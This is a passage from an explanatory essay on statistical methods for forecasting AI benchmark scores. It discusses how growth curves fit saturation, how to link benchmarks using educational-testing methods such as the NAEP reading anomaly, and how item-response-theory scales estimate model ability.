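Between 20% and 80%, the normal and logistic curves differ by less than one point, and the Gompertz curve is at most about five points above them. A single score near 50% on a 200-item test has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a handful of frontier scores isn't enough to distinguish the three curves reliably. Yet the predicted time to go from 80% to 99% ranges from under two years to over three, depending on the curve.

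The families are easier to distinguish at the lowest scores. A year before the curves reach 20%, the logistic is at 5.9% and the Gompertz at 1.3%, a gap of about three standard errors on the same test. A forecaster with reliable early scores can use them to choose between the curves, but only by assuming that whatever made scores rise slowly in the first years also determines how they rise over the last few points.

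Biologists have the same difficulty even though their data are far better. The published version of *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports that logistic and Gompertz curves both fit simulated tumour growth very well. Neither curve explains what limits the tumour's size, and a good fit to past data is no reason to prefer one of them for forecasting.

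### What the S-shape measures

The choice of curve is easier to think about once it is clear why scores follow an S at all. Suppose that the best models' ability rises by the same amount every year, and that a model solves exactly those items whose difficulty is below its ability. The score is then the share of items easier than the current model. As ability moves up through the items, a plot of the score over time is a plot of how item difficulty is distributed:

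s(t) = F(ability at time t)

where F is the share of items below a given difficulty. The score rises quickly while ability is passing through a crowded range of difficulty and slowly where items are sparse. If difficulties form a bell curve, the score follows the cumulative normal curve. A slightly heavier-tailed distribution gives the logistic. The Gompertz curve corresponds to a lopsided test with a long tail of hard items. So choosing a family of curves amounts to guessing how many very hard items the benchmark contains.

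Real models fail some easy items and solve some hard ones, which blurs the boundary but doesn't change the argument. Epoch AI plots score against ability for the benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Some curves are steep, so a small gain in ability raises a model's score across most of the test's range. Others are shallow and can separate models over a much wider range of ability.

A levelling score is therefore not evidence that ability is levelling. Curve fitting cannot distinguish between two cases that both produce an S-curve: ability rises steadily and most items are of medium difficulty, or item difficulty is evenly spread and ability growth speeds up and then slows down.

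The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticizes most uses of benchmark charts because a benchmark's designers partly determine the shape of the curve when they decide how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. A jump of 20 percentage points on a set of 300 problems might reflect a large advance in mathematics, or one new skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems. The essay advises against extending trend lines on such plots at all.

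That advice would be too strict if forecasters knew how difficult the remaining items were, because they could then predict when steadily rising ability would reach them. Fitting a curve to the scores alone means assuming that the unsolved items continue the pattern of the solved ones, which the scores cannot confirm. Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that early sales of a new technology come entirely from enthusiasts, so they may not indicate how everyone else will behave.

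### Benchmarks with a cluster of hard items

An invented benchmark shows how badly this can go wrong. Let 80% of its items have difficulties centred on the ability that models reach in year 2, and the other 20% on the ability they reach in year 6. Ability rises at the same rate throughout. The score is the sum of two logistic curves, here with k = 2:

| Year | Score | Logistic curve with an 80% ceiling |
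|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 7 | 97.6% | 80.0% |

At year 4 the forecaster has data from both sides of the midpoint, and the score has clearly flattened. A single logistic curve with a ceiling of 80% fits all five scores to within half a point. The data pass every test described so far for determining the ceiling, but the estimate is wrong by 20 points. The profile likelihood would not reveal this error, because it compares only curves within the chosen family.

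FrontierMath seems an obvious place to look for such a shelf, because Epoch AI wrote its Tier 4 problems, about an eighth of the total, to be much harder than the rest. If they also formed a separate cluster of difficulty for models, the pooled score would level off at around 87% as models finished the lower tiers, then rise again.

On the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 Pro had already solved 78% of Tier 4 while still missing 12% of Tiers 1–3. How difficult a problem seems to mathematicians is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for models. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly notes that, of two Gemini 3 models, one seemed to be ahead on the lower tiers and the other on Tier 4. So a forecaster can't safely infer the shape of F from the benchmark designers' labels.

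Scores on SWE-bench Verified did flatten for a time. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix 500 real software problems from public code repositories, using hidden tests to check each fix. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* tracks nine results that Anthropic reported for its Claude models, from 22% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The early gains between successive results were 9 to 16 points, and the later ones were 0.5 to 3.7 points. An S-curve fitted that month, with its ceiling estimated from the data, would probably have levelled off in the low 80s.

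Scores then started rising again. The *SWE-bench Verified* page on There's AI For That lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% in April. By 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97% and six other models at 95% or more.

Other evidence suggests that ability kept rising during the pause. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, but METR's estimate of the length of task the best model could manage more than doubled between January and the release of Opus 4.6. The interval around the newer estimate is wide, so this evidence is not conclusive.

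The later rise has other possible explanations. Vals AI ran the models with its own choice of agent software, which makes its scores hard to compare with Anthropic's. Some models' training data may also have included the answers. CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress Tracker* describes a successor, SWE-bench Pro, as designed to resist that kind of contamination. But even if these explanations are right, a fitted ceiling in the low 80s is still wrong as a forecast of the score, because the plateau was temporary.

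### Fitted ceilings for five benchmarks

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fits a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the frontier series of each of five well-known benchmarks, using models released up to December 2025. The fits are a small part of the paper, which is about whether AI models have a general factor of intelligence. Krakauer compares them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a curve misses the data and adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, so lower is better.

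| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |

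Each benchmark's fitted ceiling comes from the curve with the lowest AIC. This is the logistic for MMLU and GPQA Diamond and the Gompertz for HumanEval. For the two mathematics tests it is the straight line, which has no ceiling.

No model can get 104% of HumanEval's problems right. Krakauer reasonably reads the figure as a sign that the benchmark had not yet saturated, but it is also a reason to doubt the other two ceilings, 94% and 92%. The fitting procedure did not limit the ceiling to 100%, and it produced 104% because that value gave the curve the closest fit to ten data points. The same procedure produced the other two ceilings, which look like findings about their benchmarks mainly because they fall within the possible range. The 104% figure also shows that a fitted ceiling can be too high, despite the tendency towards low ceilings that Modis describes.

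The 92% ceiling for GPQA Diamond was already too low when the paper appeared in April 2026. CodingFleet lists scores of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was available by February, and 94.5% for Claude Fable 5. A 92% ceiling implies that 8% of the questions are permanently out of reach, but given these scores, that share can be at most 5.5%.

The comparison of curve families is even less secure. The logistic and Gompertz curves differ by 0.1 to 1.3 AIC points on every benchmark, far too little to choose between them. Each S-curve has four parameters, one more than the basic logistic because the floor is also free, and is fitted to seven to ten data points. A standard small-sample correction adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the AIC, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. For MMLU, this adds 20 to the logistic curve's AIC and 3 to the line's, which makes the line clearly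 better. The line would also be better on HumanEval, and the S-curve would remain better only on GPQA Diamond, by about two AIC points.

The AIC measures how well a curve fits past scores, with a penalty for each parameter, and a straight line can fit most of a rising series quite well. The measure doesn't account for whether the curve later predicts impossible scores, so a good AIC for a straight line doesn't imply that scores will rise past 100%. Krakauer also warns that the samples are small and that conclusions from them are provisional.

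### Fitting and reporting in practice

A forecaster should profile a fitted ceiling before quoting it, using values from just above the best score so far to the ceiling that an audit of the answer key supports. If the acceptable range extends to the audited ceiling, the scores provide no reason to expect a lower one, and the audited value is the better choice for L.

If the score is still rising, the fitted value is at most a lower bound. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this rule explicitly to a different kind of curve, which tracks scores as researchers draw more samples from a fixed process. It reports a limit as an estimate only if the curve has nearly stopped rising, and each limit covers only further draws from the same process. A frontier series can't meet that second condition, because next year's models come from new training methods. When benchmark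 scores flatten, forecasters should therefore look closely at the items that remain unsolved. If those items differ in kind from the solved ones, the plateau may be temporary.

The next step is to fit several families of curves and count the differences between their results as part of the uncertainty. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* does this on its noisiest benchmark, where two families give ceilings 5.5 points apart, and uses that gap as the width of the estimate. *AI in 2030* shows 90% prediction intervals around a single S-curve but says the true uncertainty is larger, because they leave out the possibility that the curve itself is wrong.

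Finally, the forecast should give a range of dates for reaching a stated score. For example, if a benchmark has gone from 20% to 80% in the past two years and its ceiling is 100%, the normal curve reaches 90% in about 6 months and the Gompertz curve in about 9. If an audit can't rule out a ceiling of 95%, the range should be 6 to 13 months, because the Gompertz curve takes nearly 13 months with that ceiling. This range doesn't include uncertainty from noise in the scores or a change in the pace of progress.

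The forecast also depends on the target score. For a target of 99%, the three families give dates from 21 to 38 months away if the ceiling is 100%, and no date if it is 95%. A couple of faulty items could also determine whether any model ever reaches 99%. A target of 90% avoids most of these problems, but it provides less information about the hardest items on the test.

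## Joining an old benchmark to its harder successor

A curve fitted to one benchmark can't forecast ability beyond that benchmark's hardest item. To continue the trend, a forecaster has to move to a harder test and needs a way to convert scores between the two. Specialists in educational testing call this conversion a link, and forecasters can estimate it from the scores of models that took both tests.

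The models used to join the two benchmarks have to be ones that both tests can measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The stronger settings of o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old language test.

### Fitting the exchange rate

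The forecaster collects models with scores on both tests from comparable set-ups, adjusts each score for the floor and ceiling, and converts it to a logit. The link is a straight line through the resulting points, one for each model:

old-test logit = a + b × new-test logit

The slope b is the number of old-test logits that corresponds to one new-test logit. The constant a is the old-test logit of a model that scores 50% on the new test. The forecaster then converts later scores on the new test into old-test logits and appends them to the old series. Any error in a and b carries over, so a converted score needs a wider error bar than the original.

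If both scores follow logistic curves in the same underlying ability, each logit rises linearly with ability, so plotting one logit against the other gives a straight line. If the tests draw on different abilities, or one score follows a different curve, a straight line is only an approximation, and only for models that score close to those used to fit it.

With more than two models, the forecaster also has to choose how to fit the line. Regressing the old logits on the new ones gives a slope of r × s_old / s_new, where r is the correlation and each s is a standard deviation. Regressing the new logits on the old ones and inverting the slope gives s_old / (r × s_new). With a correlation of 0.9, the second slope is 23% higher than the first. The usual remedy is to match the means and standard deviations of the two sets of scores, as Moses (2025) describes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*,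 a reference chapter on educational tests. This gives a slope of s_old / s_new and the same conversion in both directions.

Moses also cites a rule of thumb that two tests should correlate at 0.866 or more before anyone aligns their scales this way. At that level, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. AI benchmarks can pass this check too easily, because a set of models spanning several years will show a high correlation between almost any two tests on which newer models do better.

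### One link worked through

Suppose that two models score 90% and 95% on the old test, and 10% and 20% on the new one. They are 0.747 logits apart on the old test and 0.811 apart on the new one. If a model's logit score on the old test is a + b times its logit score on the new one, then b is 0.92 and a is 4.22. A score of 50% on the new test therefore corresponds to 98.6% on the old one.

The table shows what happens if the second model's 95% was slightly lucky or unlucky, and its true score was 93% or 97%.

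| True old-test score | Old-test logits per new-test logit | Value of a later rise from 20% to 80% on the new test | Old-test score equivalent to 80% on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.48 | 1.3 old-test logits | 98.1% |
| 95% | 0.92 | 2.6 old-test logits | 99.6% |
| 97% | 1.58 | 4.4 old-test logits | 99.96% |

If the frontier had been rising by two old-test logits a year, the later rise would represent between 8 and 26 months of progress. A two-point error is not unusual, since a score of 95% on a 200-item test will be off by at least that much about one time in five. Giving the later model the old test wouldn't help much, because it would get about four, one or no answers wrong, depending on which of the three rows is right.

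The table allows for an error in only one of the four scores. For errors in all of them, an approximate formula is:

relative error of b = √( (error of old gap / old gap)² + (error of new gap / new gap)² )

With 200 items on each test and independent errors, this comes to 65%. The exchange rate also depends on the old test's ceiling. If 2% of that test's items are faulty, so that its ceiling is 98%, the same four scores give a rate of 1.28 instead of 0.92.

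Real pairs of models can give a worse link. In the Epoch AI results described earlier, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock exam, while GPT-4o mini scored 91% and 7%. A line through those two points slopes downwards, so it would translate every gain on the mock exam into a loss on GSM8K. The next link in mathematics has a positive slope, with b at 0.45 if FrontierMath's ceiling is 57%. From o3 to GPT-5, scores rose from 84% to 91% on the mock exam and from 10% to 27% on the original FrontierMath. But the mock exam has only 45 questions, and if the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the 0.66-logit gap between their mock exam scores is also 0.66.

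### Why the overlap is in the wrong place

Researchers usually write a successor when the best models are close to full marks on the old test, and they make it hard enough to last. The models available to link the two tests therefore score near the top of the old one and near the bottom of the new one. The information a score p gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), so a score of 95% gives 19% as much as a score of 50%, and a score of 10% gives 36% as much.

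A less difficult successor would be easier to link to the old test, but models would approach its maximum score sooner. In the worked example, the midpoint of the new test is 4.2 logits above the midpoint of the old one, which is about two years of progress at two logits a year. If the difference were two logits, a model could score 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and both scores would be informative. But the best models would reach the new midpoint only a year after reaching the old one.

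A forecaster who can't choose the test can still reduce the error by choosing models that are further apart. Suppose we replace the weaker model in the example with an older one on the same line, which scores 75% on the old test and just over 3% on the new one. The relative error of the exchange rate falls from 65% to about 29%. The older model's score on the new test is imprecise, but the wider gap between the models makes that matter less.

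Joining two benchmarks requires models with scores on both, and older models often lack scores on the harder one. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services from estimates of models' capability, reports a median standard error of 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models and 0.084 for the strongest fifth. The paper had expected saturation to make the estimates least precise for the strongest models, but laboratories and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. Running a few old models on the harder benchmark may therefore improve the link more than adding another frontier model.

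### Designs from educational testing

Schools and testing companies have been linking tests for about a century. They reserve "equating" for the strictest kind of link, which makes scores on two versions of a test interchangeable. According to Moses, the versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. The conversion must also work in both directions and for every subgroup, and test-takers at every level of ability should have no reason to prefer one version. A harder successor fails the last condition by design, since a weak model that scores 50% on the old test may score 0% on the new one. Forecasters who join benchmarks are therefore using a looser kind of linking.

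The procedure above uses common test-takers, a design in which one group takes both tests. It assumes that taking the first test doesn't affect performance on the second. This is doubtful for people, and a report from the US National Academies lists fatigue, hints carried over from the first test and long gaps between sittings as problems. A fixed AI model doesn't tire, and it learns nothing between tests if each run starts afresh. The design's weakness is that forecasters have only a few models to use, and those models are not a random sample of any population.

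When two groups take different tests, testers can link the tests through items that appear in both. Scores on the shared items show how far the groups differ in ability, and testers attribute the rest of the score difference to the tests. Moses reports a long-standing recommendation that the shared set have at least 20 items or make up 20% of the test, and that it resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. Testers who use this design assume that the shared items relate to the rest of the test in the same way in both groups.

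The corrected FrontierMath comes close to this design, because more than half of the problems in Tiers 1–3 are unchanged. But most harder successors share no items with the old test, and shared items can change in difficulty even when their wording doesn't. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain in the US national science assessment that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the subject was in the news. An old public question can likewise become easier for AI models once its answer appears in their training data.

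Vertical scaling puts tests for successive school grades on one scale, so that testers can follow a child's growth for years. It is the closest match to the benchmark problem, since both the tests' difficulty and the test-takers' ability change. Neighbouring grades usually share some items, which link each test to the next, and testers chain these links across the grades. This assumes that all the tests measure one ability that increases with age, although the curriculum changes from grade to grade. If schools teach division in grades 3 and 4, a test with a lot of division will show more growth in those years than in grades 5 and 6.

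Moses quotes a description of the resulting scale as a "folding ruler". On several American scales of the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank in the higher grades, which made it look as though weaker pupils were catching up. Nobody established why, but possible causes included early estimation methods and tests that measured more than one ability. Some testing programmes avoid chaining by giving every grade an additional test that covers the whole range. An AI version of this test would need items from very easy to very hard, and its developers would have to keep running it on new models long after most items had stopped being interesting.

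### Errors over several links

A forecaster who joins four benchmarks needs three links, and the exchange rate from the last test to the first is the product of all three. If each link has an independent relative error of 29%, the combined error is about 41% after two links and 50% after three. At one standard error, the three-link rate could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.65. An error in an early link affects every later part of the series, even if the later links are accurate.

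Errors accumulate faster when they are all in the same direction. If three links each overstate the exchange rate by 10%, the combined rate is 33% too high, and adding more models of the same kind won't reduce the error.

Testing companies limit this drift by linking each new version of a test to several old ones. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT, an American college admissions test, linked each new version to four earlier ones so that a bad link could show up when compared with the others. Moses warns that drift gets worse when new versions are frequent and smaller groups take them, and AI benchmarks have both problems. A forecaster can likewise link a new benchmark directly to two or three older ones where some of the same models have taken both. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates many links at once.

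### How a successor distorts the trend

Even a precise link can be wrong if the new test is biased for or against some models. The way researchers choose its questions can cause this bias. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) names Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro as tests that researchers introduced after earlier ones became too easy. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the organisers tried each submitted question on several leading models and rejected any the models could answer.

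For example, two equally able models, A and B, attempt 100 candidate questions. Both solve the same 40, both fail another 40, and each solves 10 that the other fails. If the researchers keep only the 50 questions that A failed, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 20%. Some of A's failures will also have been bad luck, so A could score above zero on a second run with no change in the model.

The direction of the bias depends on which models are in the link. If the link compares A with a later model, their gap on the new test is too wide, so the exchange rate is too low and the forecaster understates subsequent progress. If the link uses only models that helped to filter the questions, the first model from outside that group will seem a bigger advance than it is. Leaving the filtering models out of the link is safer.

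Missing scores are another source of bias. Evaluators drop old tests, as Artificial Analysis did with GPQA Diamond, and developers have little reason to report a benchmark on which every model does well. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, only 42% of the cells contain a score. About 30 models have a score on MMLU and only 8 on SWE-bench Verified, so any link to SWE-bench Verified from that table could use at most eight models. If developers report an old test only when the score is flattering, the models with scores on both tests will have old-test scores that are too high for their ability.

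Settings and tools often change along with the test. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath under the original text limit and 29% under the higher one. The link from the mock exam has an exchange rate of 0.50 with the first score and 0.41 with the second. Epoch AI uses each model's best score across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That is sensible for measuring capability, but a model tested in five settings has more chances of a lucky high score than a model tested in one.

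Finally, a successor may test a different skill under a similar name. ARC-AGI-2 uses fixed puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games. A developer could make its models better at exploring unfamiliar games without making them better at the puzzles. The right conversion between the two scores would then depend on which developers' models were used to calculate it. American college admissions tests have this problem in a milder form. One widely used conversion links the combined ACT score, which is one-quarter mathematics, to an SAT score that is half mathematics. Moses reports that the conversion differs between male and female students largely because of this difference in weighting.

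### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils to track achievement over time, produced a well-documented false trend. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes a drop in the estimated reading performance of 17-year-olds between 1984 and 1986 that was too large to be credible. The estimate for 9-year-olds fell less, and the estimate for 13-year-olds rose slightly.

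*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), the first investigation, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out changes in how NAEP ran the test, or estimate their effect from the existing data. A panel of outside experts blamed those changes. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and answered more background questions. Jeanne Chall, a reading specialist at Harvard, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real and that a move away from phonics might have hurt weaker young readers. The panel's chairman doubted that curricula could change so quickly.

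More analysis of the same data could not settle the dispute, because the pupils and the test had both changed. A bridge study can separate the two effects because, as Haertel explains, it runs the old and new procedures at the same time. Pupils tested in the same year should do equally well on both versions, apart from chance, unless the versions differ. NAEP used its 1988 assessment to check whether the 1986 results were genuine.

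Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they found that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They admitted that they did not fully understand the 1986 results, which NAEP again left out of its trend report.

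The false trend appeared even though the questions were neither new nor harder. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributes part of the drop to changes in the questions' order and surroundings. AI benchmarks linked through common items could have the same problem. If a successor keeps the old questions but changes the prompt, the answer format or the available tools, those questions may become easier or harder.

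### When to join two series

NAEP's later decisions are a useful guide. In 2004 it changed its long-term reading and mathematics tests in several ways. *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* explains that the changes included special arrangements for pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. NAEP ran the old and new procedures side by side, and Haertel reports that the results differed by only a few points, so NAEP continued the existing trend line. In the early 1990s, by contrast, it had rewritten the content of its main reading and mathematics tests so thoroughly that it started new scales and trend lines.

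AI forecasters can run a better bridge than NAEP could. The pupils of 1984 could not come back as they were to take the 1986 test, but a forecaster can run an old model again if its weights are public or its developer still offers it. Joining the series is defensible if:

- both tests cover the same kind of task, and the models took them with the same tools and limits;
- the link uses at least half a dozen models from several developers, none of which helped to filter the new items;
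- some of those models score between about 20% and 80% on both tests;
- the exchange rate stays about the same when the forecaster leaves out any one model or developer.

A chart that joins two benchmarks should mark where they join and widen the error bars after that point. The original and corrected versions of FrontierMath are good candidates for joining, since both test the same kind of mathematics and evaluators have run some models on both. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 should not be joined, because they test different skills. METR had to make a similar decision when it changed its suite of software tasks.

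If a link fails these checks, the forecaster should show two series on separate scales, mark the models that appear in both, and forecast the new benchmark in its own units. The new series will be short, so the forecast will have a wide range. The two charts also can't show whether progress has sped up, because we don't know how many logits on one test equal a logit on the other. Separate series may show different trends over the same period, which a single joined line would hide. *Two Watches*, a study of American school tests, compares such series to watches that show different times, and Kolen describes a case in which NAEP's main assessment showed larger gains in high-school writing than its long-term one.

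## Estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale

A link between two benchmarks uses only the models with scores on both. With scores on dozens of benchmarks, a forecaster can estimate all the links together. The forecaster assigns each model one number for ability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the whole table of scores. The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

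### From single questions to whole benchmarks

The simplest version of IRT is the Rasch model. It gives the chance that a test-taker with ability C correctly answers an item of difficulty D:

P(correct) = σ(C − D)

σ is again the logistic function, so the logit of P is C − D. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one logit higher and 88% when it is two logits higher.

On any item, the logits of two AI models A and B differ by (C_A − D) − (C_B − D), which is C_A − C_B. The difficulty cancels, so every item gives the same comparison, apart from noise. Likewise, any model can be used to compare two items. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, and it makes indirect comparisons possible. Suppose that A solves item 1 in half of its attempts, and B solves item 2 in half of its attempts. A third model solves item 1 in 73% of its attempts and item 2 in 27%, so its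 ability is one logit above the difficulty of item 1 and one logit below that of item 2. Item 2 is therefore two logits harder than item 1, and B is two logits more able than A, although A and B have no item in common.

Real items also differ in how sharply success depends on ability. The two-parameter version of IRT adds a slope α for each item:

P(correct) = σ(α(C − D))

An item with a slope near zero hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Giving each item its own slope makes the formula more realistic but weakens specific objectivity. The logits of A and B now differ by α(C_A − C_B), so comparing them requires knowing the slope. Curves with different slopes also cross, so one item can be harder than another for weak models but easier for strong ones.

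*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

D is now the ability at which a model would get half marks, and α is larger when the benchmark's items are closer together in difficulty. The pairwise links of the previous section are a special case of this formula. For two benchmarks that follow it, the exchange rate b is the old benchmark's slope α divided by the new one's.

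### One prediction worked through

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the scale of its Capabilities Index (ECI). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the first ARC-AGI puzzle set has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ability of 150, the predictions are:

- WeirdML: σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37) = 59%
- ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97) = 72%

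A model at 140, below both benchmarks' difficulty, instead scores higher on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (25%). Going from 20% to 80% requires an ability increase of about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Inverting the formula converts a score into an estimated ability. The two right-hand columns below show how much that estimate changes when the score changes by one percentage point.

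| Ability | WeirdML score | ARC-AGI score | Ability points per score point, WeirdML | Ability points per score point, ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% | 1.2 | 8.4 |

A model whose only score is 72% on ARC-AGI would get an ability of 150, and one whose only score is 76% on WeirdML would get 160. The two models can be compared even though they share no benchmark, because each benchmark's slope and difficulty are estimated from other models' scores.

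ARC-AGI measures ability more precisely than WeirdML up to about 157, and WeirdML is more precise above that. At an ability of 170, an error of one percentage point on ARC-AGI would move the estimate by more than eight index points. The ability scale has no maximum, but each benchmark's score does, so the estimate for a top model depends on the benchmarks where it still fails a fair share of the items.

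### The 2025 fit

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores so that the rest overlapped enough to connect the benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs under consistent conditions, and others came from outside sources whose set-ups varied.

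The formula has an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in all. Two of these are set by convention, because the scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The researchers therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, so one unit of ability is worth one logit on WinoGrande. When they tried other benchmarks as anchors, the estimates changed very little.

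They fitted the remaining 253 parameters by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. They also penalised large parameter values using L2 regularisation with a strength of 0.1.

The gaps are in score points rather than logits, so a perfect score doesn't produce an infinite error. But once the prediction is close to 100%, a perfect score has very little influence on the estimate. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising the prediction from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 more units of ability and reduces the squared error by only 0.0001. The penalty limits how far the fit raises a model's ability for such small improvements, so a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would get a finite ability, but the penalty would determine much of it.

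The same thing happens at the bottom of the curve and affects the estimates for the hardest benchmarks. Suppose two models with abilities of 2.3 and 2.5 score 2% and 4% on a new test. The curve through those two points has a slope of 3.6 and a difficulty of 3.4. If the better model had scored 3% instead, the slope would be 2.1 and the difficulty 4.2. A difference of one percentage point in one score changes the estimated difficulty by 0.8 units, or about 17 months of progress at the rate the paper reports. The researchers think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because most of those scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

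The fit accounts for 86% of the variance in the scores, with a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points. An alternative formula, in which the score rises in a straight line and stops at 0% and 100%, did about equally well in cross-validation. The two formulas differ most near the ends of the range, so the scores provide little evidence about how a benchmark behaves as models approach its maximum.

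### A trend fitted without dates

The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power. The researchers added dates only afterwards, to plot ability over time. The ability of the best model at each date rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65.

The main advantage of a single scale over the methods in the previous sections is that it gives forecasters one series that extends beyond the useful life of any single benchmark and lets them compare models that never took the same test. The fit uses all the overlapping scores at once, so an error in linking two benchmarks does less damage than it would if the benchmarks were linked one after another. The fit also doesn't assume that ability rises steadily, so a straight trend comes from the scores rather than from a growth curve chosen in advance.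 The trend still depends on the logistic formula, which determines how much a gain near 90% counts compared with one near 50%.

To test how much the trend depended on the choice of benchmarks, the researchers refitted everything 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the refits fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The result therefore doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks, although every refit used benchmarks from the same original collection. The starting date matters more. The main analysis begins in 2023, and adding the sparse scores from earlier years lowers the rate to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46.

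A common scale can also help forecast scores on a single benchmark. If ability rises by a constant amount each year, the score follows a logistic curve over time. The curve's growth rate, k, is the benchmark's slope multiplied by the yearly rise in ability. Epoch AI's figure for reasoning models is 14 index points a year, which gives a k of about 2.9 for ARC-AGI and 1.1 for WeirdML. At those rates, scores would rise from 20% to 80% in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. Every model tested on the benchmark, including weak and old ones, helps to determine its slope, so the forecaster no longer has to estimate the growth rate from a handful of record scores.

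### How the current index treats extreme scores

Epoch AI's live index uses the same formula on a changing collection of benchmarks, which numbered 41 in mid-2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a new, Bayesian method for fitting the formula. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution of values that seem plausible before looking at the data, and updates it with the scores to give a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible ability values and an interval that contains the middle 90% of them.

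The new method assumes that real scores scatter around the predicted score μ according to a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Epoch AI sets its spread to:

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

The noise level σ_b is the standard deviation at a predicted score of 50%, and the fit estimates it separately for each benchmark. If σ_b is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 points at 50%, 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. Sampling error on a 25-item test would be the same size. A benchmark with thousands of items can have this much noise because scores also vary for reasons the formula leaves out, such as differences in set-up or a model's particular strengths.

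Least squares gave a 3-point miss the same weight at 97% as at 50%. Under the beta distribution, the miss at 97% is stronger evidence that the estimate is off. This makes better use of high scores, but with the same noise level, a single score of 99% on ARC-AGI would still estimate a model's ability only to within about 10 index points.

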